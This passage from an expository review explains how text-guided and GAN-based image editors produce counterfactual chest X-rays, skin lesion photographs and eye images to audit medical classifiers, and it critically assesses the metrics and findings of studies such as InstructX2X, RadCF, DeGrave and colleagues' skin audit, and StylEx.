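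The two readers also recorded findings that the instructions had not requested. When the instruction was to add oedema, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues consider this reasonable, because fluid in the lungs usually comes from poor heart function. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other instruction, including requests for a hernia or a lung mass. Half of the images edited to add lung nodules also showed oedema. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so it is unclear how often they would have recorded an enlarged heart without any editing.

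Unrequested changes matter to anyone who uses edited X-rays to test a classifier. Cooke and colleagues ran their edited X-rays through four existing classifiers and found that adding one finding raised the scores for others, which they took as a sign of shortcuts. But if the editor did enlarge the heart in a third of the images, a higher score for an enlarged heart is partly correct.

### How a text-guided editor works

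Most of these editors adapt Stable Diffusion, a general image generator that turns text into pictures. An autoencoder first compresses the X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers, z. In the editor that Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, describe, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes four grids of 128 by 128, a sixteenth as many numbers. The computer then mixes in random noise, ε:

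z_t = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noising step t rises. Afaq and Raza stop at step 599 of 1,000. At that step, √ᾱ is about 0.4 with Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, so the X-ray keeps roughly 40% of its original strength under heavy noise.

A network now removes the noise in 50 steps. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction and once without, and the computer exaggerates the difference:

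ε̂ = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

This is classifier-free guidance, which does the steering that a classifier's gradient did for the retinal photographs. Afaq and Raza set w to 3, and several other editors use 7.5. At the end, the decoder turns the cleaned grid back into an X-ray.

Nothing in this procedure limits the change to the lungs. The network redraws fine detail everywhere, and the instruction influences all of it. In hospital data, people with oedema tend to be older and sicker than people without it, and technicians more often X-ray them lying down. The network therefore associates the word "oedema" with all these features, and w exaggerates them all. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points to another cause, a mechanism called self-attention. It lets every position in the image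 draw on every other, so a change in one place can spread.

An extra change is not always a mistake. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* distinguishes three policies for editing one variable: keep all other variables fixed, let every variable statistically associated with it change, or let only its effects change. Under the third policy, adding oedema leaves the heart unchanged, because heart disease is a cause of oedema, not an effect. An unrestricted text-guided image editor behaves much like the second policy, whatever the user intended.

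### InstructX2X

In *InstructX2X* (MICCAI, 2025), Min, You and colleagues used four earlier methods to add oedema to one patient's X-ray, then ran the edited images through networks that estimate a person's race and age. Three of the methods had also changed the apparent race, and the fourth had changed the apparent age considerably.

They trained their own editor on 11,703 pairs of X-rays, each showing one patient at two different times. A fixed rule converted expert-checked descriptions of the difference within each pair into an instruction to "add", "remove" or "change the level". Training on pairs teaches the network what usually stays the same between two X-rays of one person.

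The second safeguard is a guidance map, G, which marks where the editor may make changes. The computer adds some noise to the compressed X-ray and has the network predict the noise with the instruction T and with an empty one:

R = normalise | ε(X-ray, T) − ε(X-ray, no instruction) |

G = M × R, position by position

R is large where the instruction affects the prediction most. M is 1 inside a preset region for the requested finding and 0 outside it. Min and colleagues made this region by merging all the boxes that radiologists had drawn around that finding in other X-rays. Only positions where G is at least 0.1 can change, so a position with R = 0.6 can be edited if it is inside the region but not if it is outside. The method holds all other positions to the original throughout the denoising. Boxes exist for only eight findings, and for any other finding M is 1 across the whole image.

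The table gives scores out of 100 for showing the requested finding and for preserving the race and age that the networks estimate from the X-ray. RoentGen and LLM-CXR generate X-rays from text. RadEdit is a diffusion editor that uses masks, and BiomedJourney was trained on pairs of X-rays with descriptions that the language model GPT-4 wrote.

| Method | Requested finding | Race kept | Age kept |
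|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 84.15 | 99.60 | 88.62 |
| RoentGen | 82.87 | 50.48 | 18.71 |
| LLM-CXR | 74.46 | 51.79 | 9.92 |
| RadEdit | 83.26 | 81.82 | 46.56 |
| BiomedJourney | 80.44 | 83.23 | 68.95 |
| InstructX2X, no map | 80.64 | 90.43 | 76.17 |
| InstructX2X, preset region only | 80.24 | 98.27 | 83.29 |
| InstructX2X, full map | 80.76 | 98.81 | 83.91 |

The low scores of RoentGen and LLM-CXR mean little, since neither was designed to edit an existing image. RadEdit's age score is more surprising because it had the same preset regions. It also received the summary from a radiology report instead of a short instruction, and that text may have specified more changes.

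InstructX2X kept race and age better than the other editors even without the map, so some of the improvement came from its training pairs. Most of the remaining gain came from the preset region. Adding R to that region raised the race score by only 0.5 points and the age score by 0.6. This weakens the claim that the map explains the edit. If the map covers the bottom of the lungs when the instruction is to add an effusion, that is largely because annotators drew their boxes there in other patients. The map also gives no information about a diagnostic classifier, because the editing doesn't use one.

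Two radiologists with 11 and 12 years of experience rated 40 edits from 1 to 5. The edits averaged 3.59 for making accurate changes that resembled natural disease progression and 3.45 for how well the map explained the edit. Ratings varied by about 1.1 points around each average, so if they follow a bell curve, roughly one in six ratings of the edits was 2 or lower. The radiologists did not rate the other editors or real pairs of X-rays. They also did not judge whether the original and edited X-rays showed the same person, which the method was designed to ensure.

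### Organ masks

Zhang and colleagues adapt Stable Diffusion to chest X-rays, then restrict its attention mechanism only during editing, without further training. A separate network outlines the organs in each patient's X-ray, so the mask is more specific to the patient than a preset region. At each editing step, the method multiplies the self-attention weights by this mask, so positions outside the organ no longer contribute.

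A similar step strengthens the disease in the image. Cross-attention links each word of the instruction to places in the image. For disease words, the computer multiplies these links by 1 + 1.5 × Ω, where Ω runs from 0 outside the target part of the lung to 1 inside it, making them up to 2.5 times as strong. The computer also measures what share of the disease words' attention falls inside the target and adjusts the image slightly to raise it.

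Removing the self-attention mask lowered structural similarity to the original from 0.80 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. Removing the part that strengthens disease words left similarity at 0.80 but lowered the score for the requested disease from 0.71 to 0.66. The two parts have different effects, as intended, but the effects are small, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. An earlier editor, ProgEmu, did slightly better on two of the four measures, although they describe their overall results as the best. No clinician rated the images.

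Masks also don't suit every change, since ageing or a different patient position alters the whole X-ray. Posada and colleagues left mask-based editors out of their retinal study because macular degeneration affects several layers across the scan.

### Fréchet inception distance

One of the measures on which ProgEmu came out ahead was the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, the most common automatic score for realism. As *medigan* (2022) describes, the computer passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs, and records its internal responses. It summarises each set by its averages, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the responses vary together. The distance is

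FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single response, this is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones average 11 with a standard deviation of 3, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better.

FID compares two sets of images as wholes, so shuffling the edited X-rays among patients would not change it. Copying original pixels also improves the score, as Jeanneret and colleagues found with faces. The FID of InstructX2X fell from 11.76 to 2.88 when the map was switched on, and part of that fall must come from the original pixels that the map protects.

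A network trained on everyday photographs is also a doubtful basis for judging medical images. *M3-Score* (2026) cites an experiment by Kelkar and colleagues in which a GAN trained on simulated medical images got good FID scores but failed to reproduce statistics that matter for image quality. Min and colleagues replaced Inception, the network FID normally uses, with a chest X-ray network. This may suit the images better, but it means their FID of 2.88 can't be compared with the 29.0 that Zhang and colleagues report.

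*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) compares scores such as FID with the ratings three readers gave to synthetic mammograms. FID got worse as the ratings rose, and a version based on a network trained on radiology images did so even more strongly. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) found that a version using a network trained on everyday photographs without labels did agree with medical experts on realism. The choice of network can therefore reverse the result, as Cooke and colleagues saw with edited X-rays. Their edits were closer to the patient's original X-ray than real follow-up X-rays were when measured with one network, but further away when measured with two others.

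### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three tests that look at individual patients and need no real picture of the patient in the other state. They follow from rules that hold in every causal model. Let E(x, a → b) be X-ray x after an edit from state a to state b, d a distance between two images, and C a classifier that estimates the state from an image. The tests are then

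composition = d( x, E(x, a → a) )

reversibility = d( x, E( E(x, a → b), b → a ) )

effectiveness = how well C( E(x, a → b) ) matches b

Composition measures whether the editor leaves an image unchanged when nobody requests an edit. Reversibility measures whether an edit followed by its opposite restores the original. Effectiveness is much the same as validity and is measured with a separate classifier. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives the full formulas.

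Xing and colleagues used all three to test their foundation model, RadCF. They pretrained it on 223,414 X-rays from one hospital, then adapted it to other collections by training a small set of extra weights. The user sets variables, such as the patient's age or whether there is an effusion, instead of writing an instruction. The model learns a smooth path between an X-ray's compressed code and pure noise. For abduction, the first step of a causal counterfactual, it follows this path to the noise using the patient's true variables. It then changes one variable and follows the path back, which should preserve the anatomy without a mask.

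The same team also replaced RadEdit's text input with such variables, which allows a direct comparison with masks. They used each editor to try to reverse the effusion label in 1,000 X-rays. Composition and reversibility are measured as distances here, so lower is better.

| Editor | Effusion changed | Sex kept | View kept | Age error in years | Composition | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
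| SDXL, text only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 74.8% | 15.0 | 0.015 | 0.488 |
| RadEdit with a mask | 56.6% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 7.0 | 0.027 | 0.107 |
| RadEdit with variables, no mask | 68.2% | 97.6% | 100% | 5.3 | 0.061 | 0.174 |

SDXL, a general text-to-image model, changed the effusion most often, but it also changed the patient's apparent sex in about a third of the X-rays. It still had the best composition score of the three models, because the composition test involves no requested edit and so cannot detect unwanted changes that occur during one. The reversibility test did reveal the problem, but it has the same weakness as Singla's there-and-back penalty: it can miss a pacemaker that disappears in the edit and returns when the edit is reversed.

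The mask gave better composition and reversibility, and the variables gave more successful edits. The edit with variables had no detectable effect on apparent age, because its age error of 5.3 years is about the same as the age-estimating network's error on unedited X-rays (5.1 years).

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition because it is ill-defined for editors that use classifier-free guidance. Guidance exaggerates the described state even when that state has not changed, so the editor may not return the original image.

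Measured effectiveness depends on the classifier used. Xing and colleagues tested the same RadCF images with six outside classifiers, and the share of X-rays with a changed effusion label ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, compared with 65.9% on their own classifiers. A rival model's share fell from 99.1% to between 62.7% and 76.6%. Its training had included a stage that rewarded it for edits that scored well on a set of classifiers, and some of its edits may have worked much as adversarial examples do. The six classifiers ranked the models in nearly the same order, so effectiveness seems more useful for comparing editors than as an absolute figure.

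### Removing tubes and pacemakers

An editor that can erase medical devices would help test for shortcuts, as Singla and colleagues did by covering pacemakers. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion to do this. Their X-rays came with yes-or-no labels instead of reports, so they turned the labels into simple captions. To remove a device, the user changes "lots of medical devices" in the caption to "without medical devices". In the examples they show, wires and pacemakers disappear and the disease remains. The editor can also remove an effusion or shrink an enlarged heart while leaving the devices in place.

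Kumar and colleagues contrast PRISM's edit with one guided by a classifier. In their example, the classifier-guided edit leaves the patient's effusion unchanged because the classifier had linked the disease to the device. They count this as a failure, but if the aim is to explain that classifier, it is the useful result because it reveals the classifier's reliance on the device. PRISM's more plausible image shows only what the generator associates with the word "effusion".

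The numerical comparison is weak. PRISM changed the pixels less than the classifier-guided editor did (0.031 against 0.091) and shifted a classifier's prediction more (0.845 against 0.781). But the two editors were scored with different classifiers and at different image sizes. Kumar and colleagues also discarded edits in which the change to the image poorly matched the change to the caption.

The researchers then retrained a diagnostic classifier with the edited images added. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 88% for effusion and by one to three points for the other three labels. The test X-rays came from the same collection, in which effusions and devices tend to occur together. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier that had stopped relying on devices to do better on these X-rays, so the edited images may have helped in some other way.

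Xing and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with a different shortcut. They built training data in which the direction of the X-ray beam strongly predicted effusion, then used RadCF to change the direction in test images. The classifier changed its answer for 59% of them. After training with altered images, that fell to 11.5%. The area under the curve on real X-rays rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the improvement. RadCF can also remove devices, with a 72.9% success rate as measured by an automatic classifier.

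Havaei, a co-author, calls the model "trustworthy and explainable enough for use in real-world clinical settings" in an article for a general audience, also called *PRISM*. The study offers no evidence for this, because no clinician rated its images.

### Measuring whether it is still the same patient

Kumar and colleagues use the average pixel difference to measure how well an edit preserves the patient's identity, but a small difference is a poor guide to identity, as in Posada's retinal scans. Checking whether race and age stay the same is better but very coarse, since it would miss the replacement of one 60-year-old woman with another of the same race.

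Posada and colleagues instead used their same-eye network, and set its threshold so that it accepted no more than 0.1% of pairs from different eyes. The identity score is the share of edited scans that the network matches to the original, counting only patients whose two real scans it also matches. This condition keeps the network's own mistakes from lowering the editor's score.

Their second measure compares the edit with a real later scan of the same eye. An image network turns the original, edited and later scans into lists of numbers, e_s, e_g and e_t. The score is the cosine of the angle between e_t − e_s and e_g − e_s, which is 1 if the edit and the real change point in the same direction. It measures whether the kind of change is right more than whether the eye still looks like the same person's, since an edit could move in the right direction and still alter the vessels.

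The X-ray studies above did not use a same-patient network, although one should be easier to build for chests than for eyes. Posada and colleagues note that the skeleton, body shape and heart outline identify people almost perfectly. They suspect this is why researchers who worked mainly with chest X-rays could take identity for granted.

A generator can get a high identity score by editing too little. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) compares two generators, and the one that preserved identity better was less effective at making the requested changes. The paper's examples of failure include X-rays with no meaningful change and X-rays in which different instructions produced the same change.

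Afaq and Raza therefore count an edit as valid only if the requested change is there, nothing else has changed and the image quality is acceptable. Their editor copies the original pixels back outside a learned mask, A:

final image = (1 − A) × original + A × edited

The arithmetic guarantees that the original is unchanged wherever A is 0, but this doesn't show that the mask is in the right place. When Afaq and Raza dropped the part of training that rewards the requested change, the error in regions that should stay the same was lowest, but the share of valid edits fell from 93.5% to 77.8%.

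They also ran the earlier editors on the same 2,400 requests. RadEdit made unrequested changes in 7% of the images, InstructX2X in 8% and PRISM in 9%, compared with 0.8% for their own editor. Min and colleagues had reported that InstructX2X did better than RadEdit, but it did not do so here. As developers of a rival editor, they may not have found the best settings for the others, and their requests differed from those Min and colleagues used.

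Two readers, whose profession Afaq and Raza do not state, checked 240 of the requests without knowing which editor had made each image. They judged 93.3% of the new editor's images and 82.1% of RadEdit's to be valid, almost the same as the 93.5% and 82.7% from the full set. The match is encouraging for the scoring method, though totals can be similar even when judgments of individual images differ. The readers did not check InstructX2X or PRISM.

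## Skin lesions: doctors name what the altered images reveal

A change that nobody requested is a fault in a text-guided X-ray editor, but it may be the most useful part of an image meant to explain a classifier, provided that the change comes from the classifier and a doctor can recognise it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) altered photographs of skin lesions to change the answers of five skin cancer classifiers. Two dermatologists then described the differences in medical terms. The study later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), includes a revised account with more cautious claims on several points.

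### Five classifiers and one task

The researchers tested how well all five classifiers distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it, such as moles. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known 2017 classifier whose developers reported "dermatologist-level" performance. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version of it has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is named after a 2020 melanoma competition and is modeled on the winning entry, but uses 3 neural networks instead of 90.

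The team extracted the apps' networks from the installation files and rebuilt them in its own software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma gave nearly the same outputs as the original (a correlation of 0.99). The audit does not cover some other prominent classifiers because their developers declined to share the models.

The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 clinical images, or ordinary photographs. They also measured accuracy on 282 photographs of people with a wide range of skin tones. These photographs were unpublished when the classifiers were built. None of the five classifiers did well on them, which gave good reason to ask what the classifiers rely on.

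### Training a generator against each classifier

The generator is a GAN based on an earlier version of the one that Singla and colleagues used for chest X-rays, so it also alters an image to get a requested score. DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier and type of image. Each minimises the sum

realism penalty + 3 × reconstruction penalty + score penalty

The score penalty works as in Singla's GAN. The reconstruction penalty is

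‖x − G(x, s)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), s)‖₁

where x is the original photograph, s is the score it already has, c is the requested score and G(x, c) is the altered version. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance. The first term covers a request for the score the photograph already has, and the second covers a change to another score and back. The earlier method multiplied this penalty by 100, and the researchers lowered the weight to 3 after checking by eye how visible the alterations were.

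DeGrave and colleagues' most important improvement on Singla's GAN is in the realism penalty. Singla's GAN can draw features that the classifier ignores, because its second network compares altered images with real ones that get the requested score. DeGrave and colleagues instead train theirs only to tell generated photographs from real ones, whatever their score.

They tested this change with a fake shortcut. They trained a classifier on ordinary skin images, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The classifier was unlikely to depend on the dot because its own training images didn't have one. The older type of GAN still changed the dot when altering the diagnosis, so an auditor could have concluded that the classifier used it. The new GAN did not change the dot.

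DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every feature that differs between their altered images matters to the classifier, but the training method doesn't guarantee this. As with Singla's pacemakers, the generator can make an irrelevant change without any reconstruction penalty if it can undo the change when reconstructing the original image. It can also leave a dot in the corner alone more easily than it can change a lesion's colour without changing its redness or texture.

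### From a photograph to a medical description

The generator made two versions of each photograph, with requested scores of 0.05 and 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the original 0.82 and the altered versions 0.08 and 0.94. The dermatologists compared the altered versions with each other, not with the original, so any flaw that the generator adds to all its images, such as a slight blur, should appear in both and not look like a difference.

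A pair passed if the classifier labelled one image benign and the other malignant, and neither dermatologist found obvious artefacts in them. The researchers kept a clinical photograph only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, which left 92. They used 100 dermoscopic images to get a similar number. The 192 images and five classifiers gave 960 pairs.

If the team screened all 889 clinical photographs, they kept only about 10%. The screening makes the five classifiers easier to compare, but may have removed some of the evidence. If a classifier depends on something the generator draws badly, its image pairs are the most likely to fail the artefact check.

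The two dermatologists were board-certified, each with six years of experience, and seem to have been Cai and Daneshjou, both authors of the study. They worked separately, and did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image it had labelled malignant. The order was random. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed and which image had more of it. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team grouped these descriptions into a standard list, so that "more skin lines", for example, became "prominence of skin grooves". The dermatologists used the list for the remaining pairs but could still add new descriptions. This is a better way to find unexpected features than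 a fixed questionnaire, which covers only features that somebody already suspects.

The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature differed and in which direction, but not on how often. DeGrave therefore warns against detailed comparisons of frequency. The study gives no single figure for agreement between the dermatologists. Its kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance, compare each dermatologist with the classifier.

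The dermatologists tended to agree with most classifiers about which image looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where kappa was negative because the dermatologists more often picked the image that ModelDerm had labelled benign. By Freiesleben's test, many of these images are adversarial examples, even though the changes are large and easy to see. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on clinical photographs, which may explain its odd behaviour.

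### Pigment, hair and pink light

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Doctors also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. The table lists the main features and how they relate to medical practice.

| Feature | Which label it went with | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Doctors use it |
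| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Doctors use it |
| Irregular mesh of pigment lines | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD (dermoscopic images) | Doctors use it |
| Bluish-white haze over the lesion | Malignant, most often for SIIM-ISIC | A known sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Possible sign of sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | May hint at the part of the body |
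| Prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May hint at age or the part of the body |
| Pink tint | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in clinical images | Unclear |

The classifiers disagreed much more about the surrounding skin than about the lesion. This suggests that they learned different incidental patterns from their training data, though chance may account for some of the disagreement. The researchers assigned a feature to "benign" or "malignant" if the dermatologists noted it about twice as often on one side as on the other. If its direction were random, a feature noted ten times would still pass this test about a third of the time, while one noted 40 times would pass about 4% of the time. The directions for common features such as dark pigment are therefore much more reliable than those for rare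 ones.

The pairs also helped explain particular mistakes. Scanoma labelled one benign lesion malignant partly because of its dark pigment and irregular mesh, and the dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. In another of Scanoma's false alarms, the altered images pointed to the lack of a net-like texture on the surrounding skin, which doctors would not consider a reason to suspect melanoma. ModelDerm missed one melanoma, and the altered images suggest it would have caught it if the lesion had been lighter and the skin less hairy.

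HealthITAnalytics quotes Daneshjou's suggestion that a classifier may have learned from many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. This could explain why hair sometimes made a "malignant" prediction more likely in the clinical photographs. But hair usually had the opposite effect in dermoscopic images, so for the same explanation to apply there, the training data would have to be skewed the other way.

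### Checking the findings on real photographs

A direct test would change one feature in a real photograph and measure the effect on the score. DeGrave and colleagues did this only for colour, because no available tool could reliably add a feature such as an irregular mesh of pigment without changing something else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images towards different hues, by a visible but not extreme amount, and ran each version through the five classifiers.

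The results matched the dermatologists' notes. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other ways of shifting the colour gave similar results. The evidence for this feature is strong because the test did not use a GAN.

The experiment supports only one of the features found in the audit, though the researchers say it validates them. The dermatologists had often noted darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions of clinical photographs, especially for SIIM-ISIC, but a similar test of brightness was inconclusive. The team darkened and brightened real photographs in three ways, and the effect on the classifiers varied considerably with the method.

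Darker skin in a picture could come from a shadow, a camera setting or the person's skin tone. The 2023 preprint presents the finding as an insight into how bias against dark skin arises, but DeGrave calls the explanation unclear and leaves the link to skin tone for future studies. A classifier that responds only to lighting could still treat people unequally, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to expose light skin correctly.

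The team made two smaller checks. It trained the generator for Scanoma three times from scratch, and the examples in the paper changed in the same ways each time. It also made heat maps with three common methods, but these showed little except that a classifier may focus on the lesion. Heat maps are bad at showing a tint that covers the whole image, or several features in the same place. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, which presents a similar auditing tool for microscope images of cancer tissue, adds that confirmation bias can lead people who see such maps to overestimate a model. For example, a doctor who sees the lesion highlighted may assume that the classifier uses it properly.

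The classifiers responded to brown spots on the skin near a lesion. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions these spots, and the preprint treats them as doubtful. However, DeGrave cites a study that found sun damage around the lesion is more common with melanomas than with harmless moles. The spots may therefore be useful for diagnosis, though some of the classifiers associated them with benign lesions.

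### Recognisable, but not a sign of disease

A pink tint is realistic, because a different lamp could have produced it. It is also spatially coherent, and the colour experiment shows that it is faithful to the classifier. But it isn't medically plausible, because no disease, recovery or treatment turns the whole photograph pink. An audit needs to find changes like this one and the port in Cohen's X-ray videos.

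A search over single pixels would probably have missed the tint, because it could have changed all five classifiers' predictions with faint speckle that gave dermatologists nothing to describe. Restricting the generator to changes that look like disease would also have hidden the problem. All five classifiers do respond to dark pigment, so drawing textbook melanomas would still have changed their predictions. The dermatologists would have recognised every feature, and the classifiers would have seemed to rely on the same features as doctors. Confining the changes to the lesion, as COGENT did with lung tumours, would have excluded the hair and the surrounding skin.

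A generator for auditing should therefore be able to produce anything that occurs in real photographs, including bad lighting. DeGrave and colleagues' generators resemble CycleGAN, which is poor at changing shapes, so they may rarely have altered the size of a lesion. Doctors consider size, and the audit could have missed a classifier's reliance on it. The generators also can't show much about things that rarely appear in the training images, such as stitches.

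The dermatologists could only report what they noticed and had words for. Classifiers can detect a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, so some useful patterns may have no medical name. Some researchers make counterfactuals without a generator, which avoids the generator's limits, but people still have to interpret the images. DeGrave and colleagues designed their audit to describe how a classifier behaves across many photographs, and say that using it to check single predictions would need separate studies.

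### StylEx: one feature at a time

Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023), who worked on a similar method, commented on the skin audit in *Explaining counterfactual images* and highlighted its use of physicians to find medically meaningful features. Their own team's study, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applies a method called StylEx to eight classifiers for photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Some do what a doctor can do, such as detecting a cataract, while others do things doctors are not trained to do, such as predicting poor blood sugar control from a photograph of the eye.

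StylEx is also a GAN. An encoder and a generator learn to reproduce each image so that the copy looks like the original and gets the same score from the classifier. Having to match the score makes the generator more likely to represent details that affect it, even faint ones. Inside the generator, a long list of numbers controls the image's appearance, and each number tends to control one visible feature.

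The computer raises and lowers each number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, regenerates the image and records how the classifier's score changes. It then ranks the numbers by how often, across many images, they change the score by more than 0.15. For the highest-ranked numbers, the researchers make short animations, each showing one feature growing and shrinking.

A pair of images from the skin audit can differ in many ways at once, and the dermatologists have to separate the differences by eye. StylEx separates them beforehand and measures how much each one changes the score, which is stronger evidence that the classifier responds to that feature. However, one number can still control two things that usually occur together. Lang and colleagues also discarded numbers that pushed the score in opposite directions, so StylEx could miss a feature that suggests disease in one group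 of patients and health in another. They expect the method to work poorly on ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, distance and lighting vary too much.

The researchers wanted classifiers with an area under the curve above about 0.8, so that there would be something worth explaining. Four of the eight fell short, scoring 0.79 for low haemoglobin, 0.78 for high blood pressure, 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for poorly controlled blood sugar. Because these classifiers are often wrong, the features found for them are less convincing as medical discoveries.

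### How the panel separated biology from confounding

A panel then discussed what each feature was and why it might help the classifier. The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, a chest radiologist, and an ophthalmologist for both kinds of eye photograph. At least six of the study's authors took part. The panel members did not rate the images independently, so there is no measure of how much they agreed.

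The first examples were signs that medical studies had already reported, so they served as a check that StylEx can find real ones. The cataract classifier responded to spoke-shaped cloudy areas in the lens, which are typical of one kind of cataract. The smoking classifier responded to wider veins in the retina, and the classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to an enlarged left side of the heart.

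For other features, the panel considered who was in the dataset. The classifier for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, gave higher scores when StylEx added thicker eyeliner. A dermatologist or eye doctor could name this feature at once, but it has nothing to do with blood. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner was also associated with a higher predicted probability that the person was female. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a clue to sex.

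The classifier for blood sugar gave lower scores to eyes with a thicker pale ring around the cornea. This was odd, because the ring usually comes with age, and blood sugar tends to rise with age too. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suggested that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in an article for Google Research about the study, list the four categories that the panel used:

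- a known association
- an association in the medical literature that may need more statistical work
- a new association that deserves investigation
- a probable case of confounding or other bias

Sorting features into these categories depends heavily on judgement. In the same eye photographs, paler eyelid edges raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The researchers present this as a possible discovery, since a disorder of the eyelid's oil glands is more common in people with diabetes. But the panel also noted make-up, hygiene and irritants as possible causes. The eyeliner result makes cosmetics a serious possibility here too, and this classifier was the weakest of the eight.

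The results from the retinal classifier for sex are similarly ambiguous. More visible blood vessels beneath the retina raised its predicted probability of "male", the opposite of what earlier research would suggest. The study's summary cites sex differences in the retina as an example of plausible new findings, but the panel suspected that the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

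A flexible panel can also explain almost any result. According to the study's results section, overexposed (darker) X-rays were more likely to be labeled "abnormal", but according to its summary, underexposed ones were. The panel attributed the effect to bedside X-rays, which are taken of sicker patients and vary more in quality. That explanation would fit either direction, so it is hard to test with this result.

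In the X-ray classifier for race, a higher collarbone, typical of bedside X-rays, lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the reverse, because Black patients in the United States are more often in hospital. It then suggested that bedside X-rays in this dataset included relatively more white patients. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that the proportions in the dataset do differ in that direction. This supports the explanation but does not prove that the classifier uses the collarbone as a clue to the type of X-ray.

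The panel was most cautious about bones. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability that the patient was Black, and studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups. The panel considered a biological cause, but also nutrition, environment and unmeasured flaws in the images, and left the question open.

Lang and colleagues call these interpretations hypotheses, and most still need an experiment. For some features, the experts could not form a hypothesis because they saw a change in the animation but could not describe or explain it. Eyeliner would be easy to test by photographing the same people with and without it. According to DeGrave, researchers have already run a similar test on skin. They compared an approved skin cancer classifier's outputs before and after marking patients' skin with surgical ink, and found that the classifier relied partly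 on the ink.

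## Heart MRI: images made from parts of several patients, and what clinicians ask for

StylEx changes one feature at a time, but its generator still has to draw that feature and may draw something that doesn't occur in any real body. Another approach is to copy the feature from someone else's scan. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart. Every pixel in the altered images comes from a scan of a real person, but a cardiologist objected that some of the resulting hearts could not exist in a real person.

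### Cutting a heart into parts

A heart MRI is a short film of the beating heart. Guo and colleagues used scans of 23,043 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and shrank each one to 50 frames of 128 by 128 pixels. They trained a network on 18,434 of these scans to recognise high blood pressure (hypertension). High blood pressure makes the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, push harder, and its muscular wall thickens over time. Doctors look for this thickening, so a good classifier should respond to it.

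This classifier was weak, with an area under the curve of 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Unequal group sizes probably inflated its accuracy of 87%, as with the retinal classifiers.

Existing software first outlines three structures in every frame: the blood-filled cavity of the left ventricle, the muscle around it (the myocardium), and the cavity of the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs.

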